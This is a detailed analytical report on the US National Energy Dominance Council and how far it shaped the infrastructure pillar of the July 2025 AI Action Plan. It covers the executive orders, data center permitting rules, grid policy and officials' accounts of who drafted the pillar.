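# The US National Energy Dominance Council and the Infrastructure Pillar of the July 2025 AI Action Plan

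## The council, the Action Plan and their legal mandates

The National Energy Dominance Council is a committee of cabinet secretaries and senior White House staff that coordinates federal energy policy and advises the president on it. President Donald Trump created it by executive order on February 14, 2025. The Secretary of the Interior, Doug Burgum, chairs it, and the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, is vice chair. On July 23, 2025, the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", a set of recommended federal policies on artificial intelligence. Pillar II of that plan concerns the data centers, chip factories and, above all, electricity that AI depends on.

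Much of Pillar II is therefore energy policy, which is the council's field. But Trump had assigned the writing of the plan to other people three weeks before the council existed. The two executive orders establish who was formally responsible for what, so they are the starting point for judging how far the council shaped the pillar anyway.

### Why AI made electricity a White House concern

A data center is a building full of computers, and data centers that train and run AI models use a great deal of power around the clock. Most of it comes from the grid, the network of power plants, high-voltage lines and local wires that carries electricity to customers. The grid stores little energy, so its operators must match supply to demand from moment to moment. A very large data center adds as much load as a city at a single point. Before it can connect, the utility or grid operator studies whether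 existing lines and plants can handle the load and what upgrades are needed. This process, called interconnection, also applies to new power plants and can take years. A company can often build the data center faster than that.

The kind of power matters as well as the amount. Gas plants are dispatchable, meaning operators can raise or lower their output on demand. The output of wind and solar farms depends on the weather, so they can serve a constant load only if batteries or other plants fill the gaps. Baseload is the demand that is always present, and the term also refers to the plants, typically nuclear and coal, that run steadily to meet it. Data centers add to this constant demand, which is the usual argument for favoring gas, coal and nuclear plants. The usual counterargument is that solar farms and batteries are quicker to build.

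Trump himself linked the council to AI when he signed the order creating it. According to AFP's *Trump creates energy council to power AI race with China* (2025), he told reporters that AI plants "need at least double the electricity we have right now". Burgum, who attended the signing, spoke of an AI arms race with China and said, "The only way we win is with more electricity." The same article reports that officials expected technology companies to need as much as five gigawatts for AI training by 2028, roughly what 5 million homes use. That is less than half a percent of the combined capacity of American power plants, which is well over 1,000 gigawatts. Training is only part of AI's consumption, but Trump's doubling looks like rhetoric. The underlying worry was real, though. AFP described a supply already strained by chronic underinvestment and the closure of aging nuclear plants, and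 technology executives who were lobbying the administration intensely for more power.

Federal permits are another source of delay. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of major actions, including decisions to approve a pipeline or lease public land. The law is procedural, meaning that an agency has to study the harm a project would do, but NEPA does not forbid the agency from approving it. The longest form of review, the environmental impact statement, can take years, and opponents can then challenge it in court. The shortest is the categorical exclusion, which covers classes of action that an agency has found normally have no significant environmental effect.

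The permitting process has just changed from what it was when the White House wrote the Action Plan. The White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026) announced that Congress had passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on the night of December 1, 2026, and Trump signed it on December 3. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* calls it the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permitting in decades, covering both renewable and fossil fuel projects. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, warned that it cuts the time for suing over a project from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026). The act also requires data centers to pay for costs that their heavy demand creates.

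### Executive Order 14213: the council

The policy section of *Establishing the National Energy Dominance Council* (Federal Register, 2025), the order that created the council, lists several reasons for producing more energy, including to lower inflation, revive manufacturing and "lead the world in artificial intelligence". AI was therefore part of the council's stated purpose from the start, five months before the Action Plan appeared.

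The same section lists the resources Trump wanted to exploit: crude oil, natural gas and several products derived from them, uranium, coal, biofuels, geothermal heat, flowing water and critical minerals. It does not mention wind or solar. The list is open-ended because it begins with "including", and elsewhere the order refers to "all forms" of energy production. But the omission fits what the council's leaders later did and said. On August 1, 2025, Burgum signed an Interior order that his department publicized as *Secretary Burgum Announces Order to Rein In Environmentally Damaging Wind and Solar Projects* (2025). Heatmap News' *Transcript* (2026) reproduces a September 2026 interview in which Wright explained why wind has no part in an "energy dominance" agenda.

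Besides the chair and vice chair, the council has 17 named members. Eight run departments or agencies: the secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense, Agriculture, Commerce and Transportation, the attorney general, and the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency. The other nine work in the Executive Office of the President. They are:

- the budget director and the trade representative;
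- the deputy chief of staff for policy;
- the president's assistants for economic policy, domestic policy and national security;
- the chairs of the Council of Economic Advisers and the Council on Environmental Quality;
- the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

*National Energy Dominance Council*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the membership as "at least 19" because the president can add other agency heads.

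The council's standing functions are almost all advisory. It advises the president on how to use his authority to increase energy production and on improving every stage from permitting to export. It also helps him bring government and energy companies together. It must recommend a National Energy Dominance Strategy, with long-range goals for cutting regulation and attracting private investment, and advise on keeping energy production policies consistent with it. The Department of Energy's *About NEDC* repeats these functions as the council's purpose and lists Executive Order 14156, in which Trump declared a national energy emergency, among the related orders.

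Trump also gave the council tasks to complete within 100 days, a deadline Morgan Lewis calculated as May 25, 2025. The task most relevant to AI was to advise him on what each agency could do under its existing powers to increase energy production. The order's examples are rapidly adding electricity capacity, speeding up approvals for infrastructure, approving gas pipelines to places such as New England and Alaska, reopening closed power plants and bringing small modular nuclear reactors into service. The council also had to propose a public awareness plan, review the most critical energy markets, advise on incentives for private investment, identify practices that raise energy costs, and consult states, localities, tribes and companies.

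If the council met the deadline, Trump had its advice about eight weeks before the Action Plan came out. The advice could have influenced the plan, but the timing is weak evidence that it did, because the advice went to the president and the order does not require its publication. Adam Elder, a critic of the council, complained of its secrecy in *Trump's Energy Council Is a Massive Sham* (*New Republic*, October 2026).

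The order does not allow the council to issue permits, write regulations or spend money on power plants. Agencies must cooperate with it and supply the help, information and advice its chair reasonably requests, "to the extent permitted by law", and a closing clause preserves the legal authority of every department. Morgan Lewis noted that the order contains little on how the council would achieve its aims, and suggested that it might rely on the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to direct energy production and sales in an emergency. During California's energy crisis of 2000–2001, officials used the act to compel gas suppliers to sell to the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Those powers belong to the president, so the council could only recommend that he use them.

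This limit matters less in practice because the chair and vice chair run departments with large powers of their own. Burgum can approve a project on federal land as Secretary of the Interior, though not as chair of the council. He issued his August 2025 order on wind and solar as Secretary. When Interior or Energy acts on a goal it shares with the council, the action alone does not prove that the council was involved, so the council's own contribution is hard to isolate.

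The council also reports to the Office of the White House Chief of Staff, which the chair consults when convening meetings, and the chair has a standing seat on the National Security Council. The order directs him to coordinate, when appropriate, with the president's assistants for economic policy, domestic policy and national security. It does not direct him to coordinate with the president's science and technology assistant or his AI adviser, the two people most closely associated with the Action Plan.

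### Executive Order 14179: the Action Plan

Trump ordered the Action Plan on January 23, 2025, which was 22 days before he created the council. His Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is mostly about undoing President Biden's AI policy. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's October 2023 AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new aim, "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

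Section 4 gave three officials 180 days to write a plan to achieve that aim. They were the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, Michael Kratsios, who also directs OSTP; the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, David Sacks; and the national security adviser, a post that Secretary of State Marco Rubio also held by July. They had to coordinate with the assistants for economic and domestic policy, the budget director, and the heads of any agencies that Kratsios and the national security adviser considered relevant.

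This order does not mention the council, which did not yet exist. It also does not mention energy, electricity or data centers. Its opening paragraph credits American success in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit. The decision to make infrastructure one of the plan's three pillars came later, during the drafting, and the council is only one possible source of it. Trump had declared the energy emergency on January 20, before he signed either order. The drafters also had more than 10,000 responses to a public request for information. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, found many of the respondents' recommendations in the finished plan, including streamlined permitting.

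The plan has three pillars:

- Pillar I, "Accelerate AI Innovation", combines deregulation with research funding and wider use of AI in business and government.
- Pillar II, "Build American AI Infrastructure", covers permits, the electric grid, chip factories, secure data centers, the workforce to build them, and cybersecurity.
- Pillar III, "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security", aims to sell American AI to allies and keep advanced technology from rivals.

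CSET stressed that the plan's proposals "are just that" and are limited by the tools available to the federal government. The plan itself did not change any agency's rules. On the day of its release, Trump signed three orders to carry out parts of it, including Executive Order 14318 on data center permits.

### The formal division of labor

Put side by side, the two orders produce the following arrangement.

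| Post, with holder in July 2025 where relevant | Role in writing the Action Plan | Place on the council |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology assistant and OSTP director (Kratsios) | Drafter | Member |
| Special Advisor for AI and Crypto (Sacks) | Drafter | None listed |
| National security adviser and Secretary of State (Rubio) | Drafter | Member, through both posts |
| Economic policy assistant, domestic policy assistant, budget director | Coordination | Members |
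| Secretary of the Interior (Burgum) | Only if deemed relevant | Chair |
| Secretary of Energy (Wright) | Only if deemed relevant | Vice chair |

CSET named Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio as the plan's authors. Five of the six White House posts that Trump named in the AI order also carry a seat on the council; Sacks's post is the exception. Kratsios and Rubio could therefore hear the council's views while they were writing, without a special channel. Burgum and Wright, however, had no right to take part in the drafting as leaders of the council. They could formally take part only as heads of departments, at the discretion of Kratsios and the national security adviser. Energy and Interior were obvious departments to consult once the drafters had decided to write about the grid and federal land, but a duty to consult them would fall well short of joint authorship.

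### Who holds these posts in December 2026

The people at the top of the council have changed less than the AI staff. Burgum was still Secretary of the Interior, and so chair, on September 24, 2026, when Thompson (2026) attacked his record in *How the Interior secretary has let down public lands and the nation*. Wright was still Secretary of Energy the next day, when Heatmap News published an interview with him. Kratsios was still OSTP director and an assistant to the president on November 2, according to *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026).

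Jarrod Agen, the council's executive director, runs its staff. He appears as "the White House's Jarrod Agen" in an undated CSIS podcast episode, *Jarrod Agen on Energy Dominance, Permitting Reform, and Europe's Energy Future*. On December 1, 2026, *White House energy director urges Congress to pass permit reform bill* (Carter, 2026) reported a last push for the new permitting law by an official whose description fits Agen's job. There has been turnover below him. Peter Lake, a grid specialist with a large part in the administration's energy and AI agenda, was leaving in July 2026, according to *Power grid guru Peter Lake to leave Trump's Energy Dominance Council* (Siegel and Tamborrino, 2026). By September, Nick Elliot was representing the council in public as its Senior Director of Power, at CSIS's *Powering America* event.

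By June 8, 2026, Sacks had left the post he held when he helped write the plan. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026), published that day, called him the former AI czar. He seems to have kept some role, since the headline of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* described him in September as a top Trump adviser on AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser who had also shaped the plan, was due to leave at the end of June, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026).

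The chief of staff's office, to which the council reports, also has a new head. Stephen Miller replaced Susie Wiles on November 9, 2026, a change that WFTV's *Susie Wiles, Chief of Staff to leave White House* (2026) reported three days earlier. Wiles had by then spent about eight months directing the agencies that handle AI policy, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. The chief of staff's office therefore oversaw both energy and AI policy for much of 2026. Trump had written the office's role into the energy order in 2025 but not into the AI order.

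## What the policy texts show

The infrastructure pillar recommends 29 actions under eight headings. Eleven concern permits and the electric grid, and most of these serve aims that Trump had given the council five months earlier. The other 18 deal with chip factories, secure data centers, worker training and cybersecurity, which the council's order barely addresses. Other documents could also explain much of the overlap, especially an order that President Biden signed in his last week in office.

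### The pillar beside the council's mandate

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, begins the pillar with electricity. It argues that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. This history is imprecise, since American electricity generation roughly doubled between 1975 and 2005 and leveled off only after that. But Trump and Burgum made the same argument when Trump created the council. The table compares the pillar with the council's founding order, subject by subject.

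| Subject | Council's order, February 2025 | Infrastructure pillar, July 2025 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitting | Improve permitting for all forms of energy; speed up approvals for energy infrastructure | Create categorical exclusions for data centers; speed up permits; loosen air, water and waste rules | Close, but the pillar adds data centers and chip factories |
| Federal land | No instruction about sites | Find sites for data centers and the power plants that serve them | Weak |
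| Existing power plants | Reopen closed plants; raise awareness of the risks of removing reliable sources | Prevent the "premature decommissioning" of critical plants | Close |
| New power plants | Add capacity rapidly; bring small modular reactors into service | Connect "reliable, dispatchable" sources quickly; embrace enhanced geothermal, fission and fusion | Close |
| Power markets | Review the most critical energy markets; advise on investment incentives | Reform markets so that financial incentives favor grid stability | Partial |
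| Chip factories | A general wish to lead in manufacturing | Drop extra conditions on chip subsidies; bring AI tools into chipmaking | None |

The council's order and the pillar share aims but not wording. The order does not contain the words "grid", "dispatchable", "baseload" or "interconnection", and the pillar does not mention coal, natural gas or pipelines, which are prominent in the order. The pillar's grid section was not copied from the council's mandate, but it resembles how the council's staff later talked. In CSIS's *The National Energy Dominance Council* (2025), an interview held six weeks after the Action Plan came out, Jarrod Agen described a plan to stabilize, optimize and grow the grid.

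The grid section also contains ideas that do not follow from a mandate to produce more energy. The AI Action Plan calls for large consumers to manage their power use when the grid is under strain, and for existing lines to carry more electricity. It also calls for "every corner" of the grid to meet nationwide standards for resource adequacy, meaning enough generating capacity to cover demand. The law firm Davis Polk saw this as a departure from the plan's general deregulation and a sign of closer federal scrutiny of state utilities. It also pointed out that the plan does not specify how to reform power markets, which could involve, for instance, paying power plants more for reliability or rewarding customers for cutting demand.

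Josh T. Smith of the Abundance Institute, quoted in FedScoop's *Energy agenda for Trump AI plan*, was surprised that the AI Action Plan included nothing about off-grid data centers, whose operators buy power directly from a supplier instead of the local utility.

The pillar also covers much besides energy that is unrelated to the council. It calls for data centers that can protect military and intelligence work from the most capable foreign governments. Six actions concern training, including for the electricians and heating and cooling technicians who build and run data centers. Eight more deal with cybersecurity, secure AI systems and responses to AI failures, and include a new center for operators of critical infrastructure to share information about AI threats.

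### One mention, and no lead agency

The AI Action Plan mentions the council once in its infrastructure pillar, in a list of steps Trump had already taken to speed up construction. The other items are his changes to NEPA regulations, a program to modernize permitting technology and the United States Investment Accelerator. The plan then says, "Now is the time to build on that momentum," but it assigns the council no task in this pillar.

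The National Energy Dominance Council worked with the White House Council on Environmental Quality on a Permitting Technology Action Plan, according to *One Year In* (2026), a summary of the energy council's first year by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group. The plan requires agencies to use digital and AI tools in environmental reviews. One of the infrastructure pillar's seven permitting actions is to expand the use of AI in such reviews. The energy council may therefore have helped start work that the pillar's drafters wanted to extend, although the example the pillar gives is PermitAI, an Energy Department project.

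Another of the seven appears to come from Kratsios's side. It would keep technology from adversary countries out of data centers and the energy and telecommunications systems that support them. Davis Polk reports that Kratsios traced the plan's security recommendations to the first Trump administration, when officials struggled to persuade stakeholders to remove banned foreign equipment.

Elsewhere, the plan often uses the words "led by" to name the agency responsible for an action, but it does not do so for any of the seven permitting actions or four grid actions. Commerce leads both chip actions. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and a Commerce standards institute lead the work on security standards for data centers, and the Labor and Homeland Security departments lead much of the rest. OSTP, whose director helped write the plan, leads nothing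 in this pillar either and is mentioned in it only once, among the offices that should coordinate sharing information on AI vulnerabilities.

The energy actions may lack agency labels because no single agency could lead the work. Many agencies conduct NEPA reviews, while the states and an independent federal commission regulate most of the power business. The labels could also have been left out so that the council could coordinate the work, but the last grid action makes this less likely. It calls for a "strategic blueprint" for energy without saying who should write it, although the council already had a duty to recommend a national energy strategy. If the drafters had regarded the grid agenda as the council's, they would probably have said so there.

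### How Executive Order 14318 works

On the day the plan came out, Trump issued an order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), that turned many of the plan's permitting recommendations into instructions. It applies to two kinds of project. A Data Center Project is a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new load for training or running AI models, or for related simulation and synthetic data. A Covered Component Project builds or manufactures things these data centers depend on, such as power lines, gas turbines, chips, network switches and storage equipment.

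Either kind becomes a Qualifying Project, and so eligible for the order's benefits, if it passes any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, as determined by the Secretary of Commerce;
- it adds more than 100 MW of electric load;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

A Data Center Project passes the load test by definition, so the other tests matter mostly for suppliers, such as a chip factory or a transmission line, that may use little power themselves.

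| Step | What the order provides | Who acts | On the council? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial support | Loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives or agreements to buy a project's output | Commerce, consulting OSTP | Both |
| Environmental review | Identify existing categorical exclusions within 10 days; create new ones | Agencies, with the Council on Environmental Quality | Its chair |
| FAST-41 | Publish permitting timetables; move eligible projects into the full process | Executive director of the federal Permitting Council | No |
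| Pollution rules | Change air, water, waste and chemical rules; identify polluted sites for reuse | Environmental Protection Agency | Yes |
| Endangered species | Review ten years of common construction work together | Interior and Commerce, with the agency responsible for the project | Interior and Commerce |
| Water permits | Decide within 180 days whether data centers need their own nationwide permit | Army civil works office | No |
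| Federal land | Authorize projects on chosen sites; lease land on military bases | Interior and Energy; Defense | All three |

Congress created the FAST-41 process in 2015 to coordinate federal reviews of large infrastructure projects. Under the order, the Permitting Council's director can first list a Qualifying Project as a "transparency project", which puts its schedule on a public website. The director must then help eligible projects become "covered projects", which receive the full coordination.

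The order is weaker than the plan on water permits. Builders often need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill wetlands or streams, and a nationwide permit approves a whole class of such work in advance. The AI Action Plan recommends that any new nationwide permit for data centers let builders start without notifying the Corps. In the order, Trump told the Army only to study whether data centers needed a nationwide permit of their own.

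OSTP's role on finance goes a little beyond consulting, because agencies must also send its director a list of existing programs that could support Qualifying Projects. The council has no role. Most of the officials with tasks under the order are council members, but that is weak evidence of the council's influence, because it includes so much of the cabinet that almost any infrastructure order would assign most of its tasks to members.

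The omission is more telling because some of Trump's other executive orders set out a specific role for the council, as *'Black box'*, an E&E News investigation of the council, noted two months earlier (Anchondo and Stevenson, 2025). The order's closing section charges the cost of publication to the Energy Department, which is led by the council's vice chair, Wright. That suggests the department had a stake in the order, though not that Wright was acting for the council.

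### Two worked examples

Suppose a company plans a 150 MW data center for training AI models, with its own gas turbines. The project costs $1 billion, of which federal grants and loans provide $400 million. The data center's load is above 100 MW, so it is a Data Center Project and qualifies without a decision by a cabinet secretary. The turbines are covered because they serve the data center. The company would probably also pass the spending test, since its own share is $600 million.

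The $400 million in federal money is 40 percent of the cost. The order presumes that support below 50 percent does not give an agency substantial control over a project, so the money would not normally count as a major federal action or trigger a NEPA review. At $500 million the company would lose that presumption, and the agency would have to judge how much control it had.

The presumption covers only the funding. A federal decision to let the company build on federal land, or to grant a Corps permit for a stream, can still require a NEPA review unless a categorical exclusion covers it. The order directs the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permitting by changing its regulations, but it does not waive the air permit the turbines would need.

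A $600 million factory that makes chips for AI data centers and uses 40 MW would be too small to pass the load test. It would still be a Covered Component Project, because the order lists semiconductors as covered components, and it would qualify if Commerce found that the sponsor had committed at least $500 million. If federal grants paid $150 million of the cost, the sponsor's own $450 million might fall short. The factory would then need to qualify on national security grounds or be designated by one of the four secretaries. A factory of the same size that made chips only for cars would probably not qualify, because data centers do not depend on its products.

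### Wind and solar

The order's list of covered components includes equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power and "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources". Dispatchable and baseload are different properties, and a wind or solar farm on its own has neither. The order does not mention wind or solar, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *Watt's Next?* that the definition excludes intermittent renewables.

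That reading probably matches what the White House intended, but the text is less definite. The word "including" comes before the list, and the general definition covers any infrastructure on which a data center depends, so a developer whose solar farm and batteries supply a data center could argue that they fit. The counterargument is that the phrase about dispatchable baseload sources would be pointless if every kind of power plant already counted. A cabinet secretary could not settle the matter by designating the project, because a secretary can designate only a project that already meets one of the two definitions.

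In practice, the officials in charge matter more than the grammar. The council's order also has an open-ended list that omits wind and solar, and Burgum's priorities for the council in February 2026 were critical minerals, power supply, oil and gas, and power lines and gas pipelines. Stevenson and Anchondo (2026) wrote in *Trump’s ‘energy dominance’ council in search of projects to champion* that wind and solar developers "need not apply". Those developers could still gain indirectly. DWT observed that new transmission lines, which the order does list, would also carry renewable power.

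The exclusion hinders a plan that depends on speed. Marshall (2025) reports in *White House unveils sweeping AI action plan to remake grid* that solar was the country's fastest-growing source of power when the plan came out. Critics told her that cutting support for renewables would hold back data centers.

### Other possible sources of the pillar

Executive Order 14318 revoked *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which Biden had signed on January 14, 2025, but reused most of its methods. Biden had told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each where companies could build AI data centers. Agencies with lending powers had to check whether they could finance the projects. Others had to propose new categorical exclusions within 120 days, and the Permitting Council had to explain FAST-41 to developers.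 Biden also gave the Army 180 days to review its nationwide permits for use by data centers, the same deadline as in Executive Order 14318.

Many of Biden's measures applied only to projects on federal sites, where companies had to obtain enough new clean power to match their data centers' consumption hour by hour and pay for the transmission lines they needed. Trump dropped the clean power requirement and extended faster permitting to private land.

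Biden's order is a much closer model for Trump's on permits, land and finance than the council's mandate is. It was still in force while the drafters worked, and some of the work on federal sites, which did not require the council's advice, was already under way. Marshall reports that Wright had proposed 16 federal sites for data centers earlier in 2025. By the day of the plan's release, the Energy Department had chosen four, which DWT lists as Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River.

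Trump's orders from the spring of 2025, rather than Biden's order, explain the pillar's preference for dispatchable plants and its aim of keeping old ones open. In April Trump signed orders to revive the coal industry and strengthen the grid. The grid order directed the Energy Department to keep plants critical to reliability from closing. He signed orders on nuclear power in May. Together, these orders supplied most of the policy in the grid section, except for market reform and flexible demand.

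These orders cannot be fully separated from the council as a source, however. The coal order directed the council's chair to classify coal as a mineral, which made it eligible for federal support. Tiber Creek Group lists helping to carry out the nuclear and baseload orders among the council's accomplishments, though it does not credit the council with writing them. If the drafters borrowed from the spring orders, they may have picked up the council's ideas secondhand.

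Companies and trade groups are another plausible source, since CSET recognized many recommendations from the public comments in the plan. Industry was also making the same case to the council. When Trump created it, Jim Matheson, head of the association of rural electric cooperatives, complained that "always-available baseload power is being forced to retire" too early. His statement appears in the White House's *National Energy Dominance Council Paves Way for Unleashing American Energy* (2025), a collection of endorsements. Industry could have influenced the council and the plan's drafters separately, in which case they would have reached similar positions without consulting each other.

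### The council's unpublished advice

The council's advice would be the best evidence for distinguishing between these explanations, but the council does not appear to have published its recommended strategy or its 100-day advice to Trump.

Anchondo and Stevenson looked for signs of the council's work on May 28, 2025, three days after the deadline, and found no website or staff list. Roger Pielke Jr. of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told them, "It's just kind of a black box." The White House did not answer their questions about what the council was doing.

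The council has since become more visible, but the strategy has not appeared. In mid-2026, the Department of Energy's page about the council still listed the strategy as one of the council's duties, with no finished document. Tiber Creek Group's May 2026 list of accomplishments does not include one either.

The council may have advised Trump in private, as the order allowed. Jeremy Harrell, a supporter of the council who runs the conservative clean energy group ClearPath, told Anchondo and Stevenson that it would focus less on reports than on "direct action" by agencies. If it worked this way, the council could have influenced the pillar through meetings and drafts that left no public text to compare with the pillar.

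## What officials and reporters say about who did what

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Action Plan, has described the work in several long interviews and does not mention the council in at least two of them. MeriTalk reported that he was a senior policy adviser at OSTP from mid-April until August 11, 2025. By his account, OSTP controlled the text throughout. But he also called the section on the electric grid a preview of plans already under way, without saying whose they were. That remark leaves the most room for a large contribution by the council.

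### How OSTP wrote the plan

A week after the plan came out, Kratsios described how it came about in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). He said there had been a debate during the presidential transition about whether to write another AI strategy at all, and that he and his colleagues decided they wanted actions agencies could start quickly. He did not mention the council, Burgum or Wright, even when the interviewer raised the tens of gigawatts of new power that data centers might need.

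The interviewer asked Kratsios how he would judge whether the country was building fast enough. He said he would probably track the time from a company's first application to its approval and the start of construction. That would measure permitting, but a data center with all its federal permits can still wait years for a grid connection, and Kratsios did not offer a measure for that.

In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball said that OSTP "held the pen", and that he held it personally for most of the process. When two agencies wanted conflicting changes, he decided between them. He had a draft by late April, about two weeks after he arrived, and he estimated that it was 75 percent similar to the published plan. He worked that fast because he had done most of the research before joining the government.

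Ball spent the next two and a half months negotiating with agencies in 20 to 40 simultaneous reviews. Each agency received the recommendations that named it or touched on its work, along with any others under the same heading. Energy and Interior therefore probably reviewed the permitting and grid sections, though neither department has a lead role in them. The agencies saw the whole plan only at the last minute, but White House offices received it about a month before its release. If Ball counted the council among those offices, it probably saw the full text in June.

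When Ball finished his first draft, the council barely had a staff. Anchondo and Stevenson reported in late May that an executive director had already left. They named two staff members, including Brittany Kelm, formerly of Shell and Valero, who had started that month. The council's staff is therefore unlikely to have written the first version of the infrastructure pillar, but they could have affected later versions. Ball's 75 percent figure describes the whole plan, so the grid section may have changed much more than the rest.

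Ball told Statecraft that OSTP also ran the agency reviews of the three executive orders that accompanied the plan. His account fits Executive Order 14318, in which Trump gave a role to OSTP but not to the council.

### Where the energy proposals came from

Ball had little background in energy when he joined OSTP. In *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast recorded on his last day there, he said he had been a fairly narrow scholar of AI policy, interested in subjects such as legal liability, and that the job had made him study the grid in depth. He told Statecraft that several public comments on data center power were "enormously useful" in helping him learn the subject.

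The grid section was the one part of the plan he wished OSTP had made more specific. He told Frazier and Rozenshtein that it was "more of a preview" of plans in motion, and that OSTP had kept it general because the details were extremely complicated and not yet ready. He then said that there were exciting ideas there that he had developed, but the transcript is machine-generated, and it is unclear whether he meant the published section or the unfinished plans behind it.

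The Energy Department and the council are most likely responsible for those plans. OSTP does not run grid programs, and Ball estimated that it had 25 or 30 staff in total when he left. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he advised people to have well-developed policy ideas before entering government, because they will have no time to develop them there. By his own description, he did not arrive with a grid policy. Specialists outside OSTP probably supplied much of the grid policy, though some of the ideas may well have been his.

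Ball had a reason to play up his own part, since he was returning to a career as a writer and think tank fellow. His admission that the grid section depended on unfinished plans is more believable because it goes against that interest. The same is true of his statement in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* that the plan would be "far weaker" without the agencies' input.

Ball described the approach to federal land as the drafters' choice, telling Statecraft that he wanted to "turn down the volume" on Biden's idea of building data centers there. He did not think a shortage of land was holding companies back, and he expected the federal government to be a bad landlord. He also feared that voters would see the policy as a public sacrifice for distant billionaires. Agencies could still offer sites where it made sense. Federal land is among Burgum's responsibilities as Secretary of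 the Interior, but Ball did not mention him or his department when explaining the decision.

The evidence about Sacks's role is thinner. Plautz (2025), in *Energy is AI's barrier to entry. David Sacks knows it*, quotes him telling Fox News in January 2025 that building the biggest data centers "is still an advantage". Sacks added that he would work with Trump to make them easier to power. He said this before the council existed, so the drafters did not need the council to interest them in electricity. But the White House did not answer Plautz's questions about Sacks's role, and his public remarks do not connect him to any specific energy proposal in the plan. Three days before Trump created Burgum's council, Plautz suggested that "some direction could come from" it.

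Wright and Burgum were making their case in public while OSTP worked on the plan. Utility Dive reported that Wright promised in early February that his department would use "all lawful authorities" to strengthen the grid, including transmission. The Washington Times (2025) reported on May 5 that Burgum was pushing for new data centers and believed that "China is winning on electricity". The plan's drafters could have picked up both points from the news. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan overlooks industry’s looming power crisis* (2025) found little in the plan's energy proposals that the administration had not said before, which makes it harder to credit any one office with the proposals.

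### How the council describes its work

Jarrod Agen, the council's executive director, described it to CSIS on September 4, 2025, as a start-up within the White House. He said that in the early days nobody in the White House knew what the council was. He also said it had hired people directly from oil and gas, coal, mining and nuclear companies instead of "a bunch of academics". It served as an entry point for companies whose projects were stuck in permitting and for foreign governments that wanted to buy American gas. One visitor was a paper manufacturer that wanted to generate its own power.

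Agen talked mostly about gas exports, pipelines and nuclear power. He cited AI as a reason to build more of everything and said that Wright and Burgum were "very involved" in finding enough energy for it. He did not mention OSTP, Kratsios, Sacks or the Action Plan. This omission is stronger evidence than Kratsios's failure to mention the council, because the interviewer had asked Agen for a list of successes six weeks after the White House published a prominent plan with a long section on energy. He listed the end of Biden's limits on gas exports, a technical change that let offshore rigs produce more oil, and faster permits. If the council had written part of the plan, he would have had good reason to say so. However, the interviewer did not ask him about the plan, and Agen was about to leave for a gas industry conference.

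Richard Goldberg, who helped set up the council, made larger claims for it. Jewish Insider reported that he compared it to a National Security Council for energy, which would imply a central role in making policy. But in *Inside the White House's National Energy Dominance Council* (Cai and Lefebvre, 2025), he described its goal as speeding up projects, from years to days. Agen likewise spoke of cutting permitting times from two years to two weeks. Both men judged success much as Kratsios did, by how quickly the government approves things. They shared that aim, but it is a common one, as Agen said that everybody who came to see him complained about permitting.

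By the fall the council had filled out. Bravender (2025), in *Here’s who’s staffing the White House energy council*, described a small team of energy industry alumni and political insiders. The staff list that Tiber Creek Group published in May 2026 includes several people who could have written a grid program:

- Peter Lake, who led the council's work on the grid, had chaired the Texas Public Utility Commission.
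- Nick Elliot, who worked on resource adequacy and grid infrastructure, had directed the Energy Department's Grid Deployment Office.
- Blake Deeley, a policy adviser, came from the American Clean Power Association, a trade group whose members include wind and solar companies.

The list does not show anyone assigned to AI. It also gives no starting dates, so readers cannot tell from it whether Lake or Elliot was at the council while Ball was drafting.

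### Stabilize, optimize, grow

The council and the plan match most closely in their steps for the grid. Agen told CSIS that his team had a "three-phase approach": stabilize the grid, chiefly by using emergency powers to keep existing plants open; optimize it with better lines and substations; and grow it by building nuclear plants, data centers and transmission together. The last grid action in the Action Plan lists the same steps in the same order: stabilize today's grid, optimize what already exists, and grow the grid for the future.

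The Energy Department later organized its own grid work in the same way. Its *Office of Electricity Strategic Plan* (2026), published in March, has three "strategic pathways" (stabilize, optimize and grow) and links them to winning the AI race. Katie Jereza, the assistant secretary in charge of that office, had explained the steps to its subscribers in *A special message from Office of Electricity (OE) Assistant Secretary Katie Jereza*, an undated notice about a departmental reorganization. Stabilizing meant dealing with immediate threats to reliability, optimizing meant improving the grid's performance while keeping it affordable, and growing meant drawing on more energy resources.

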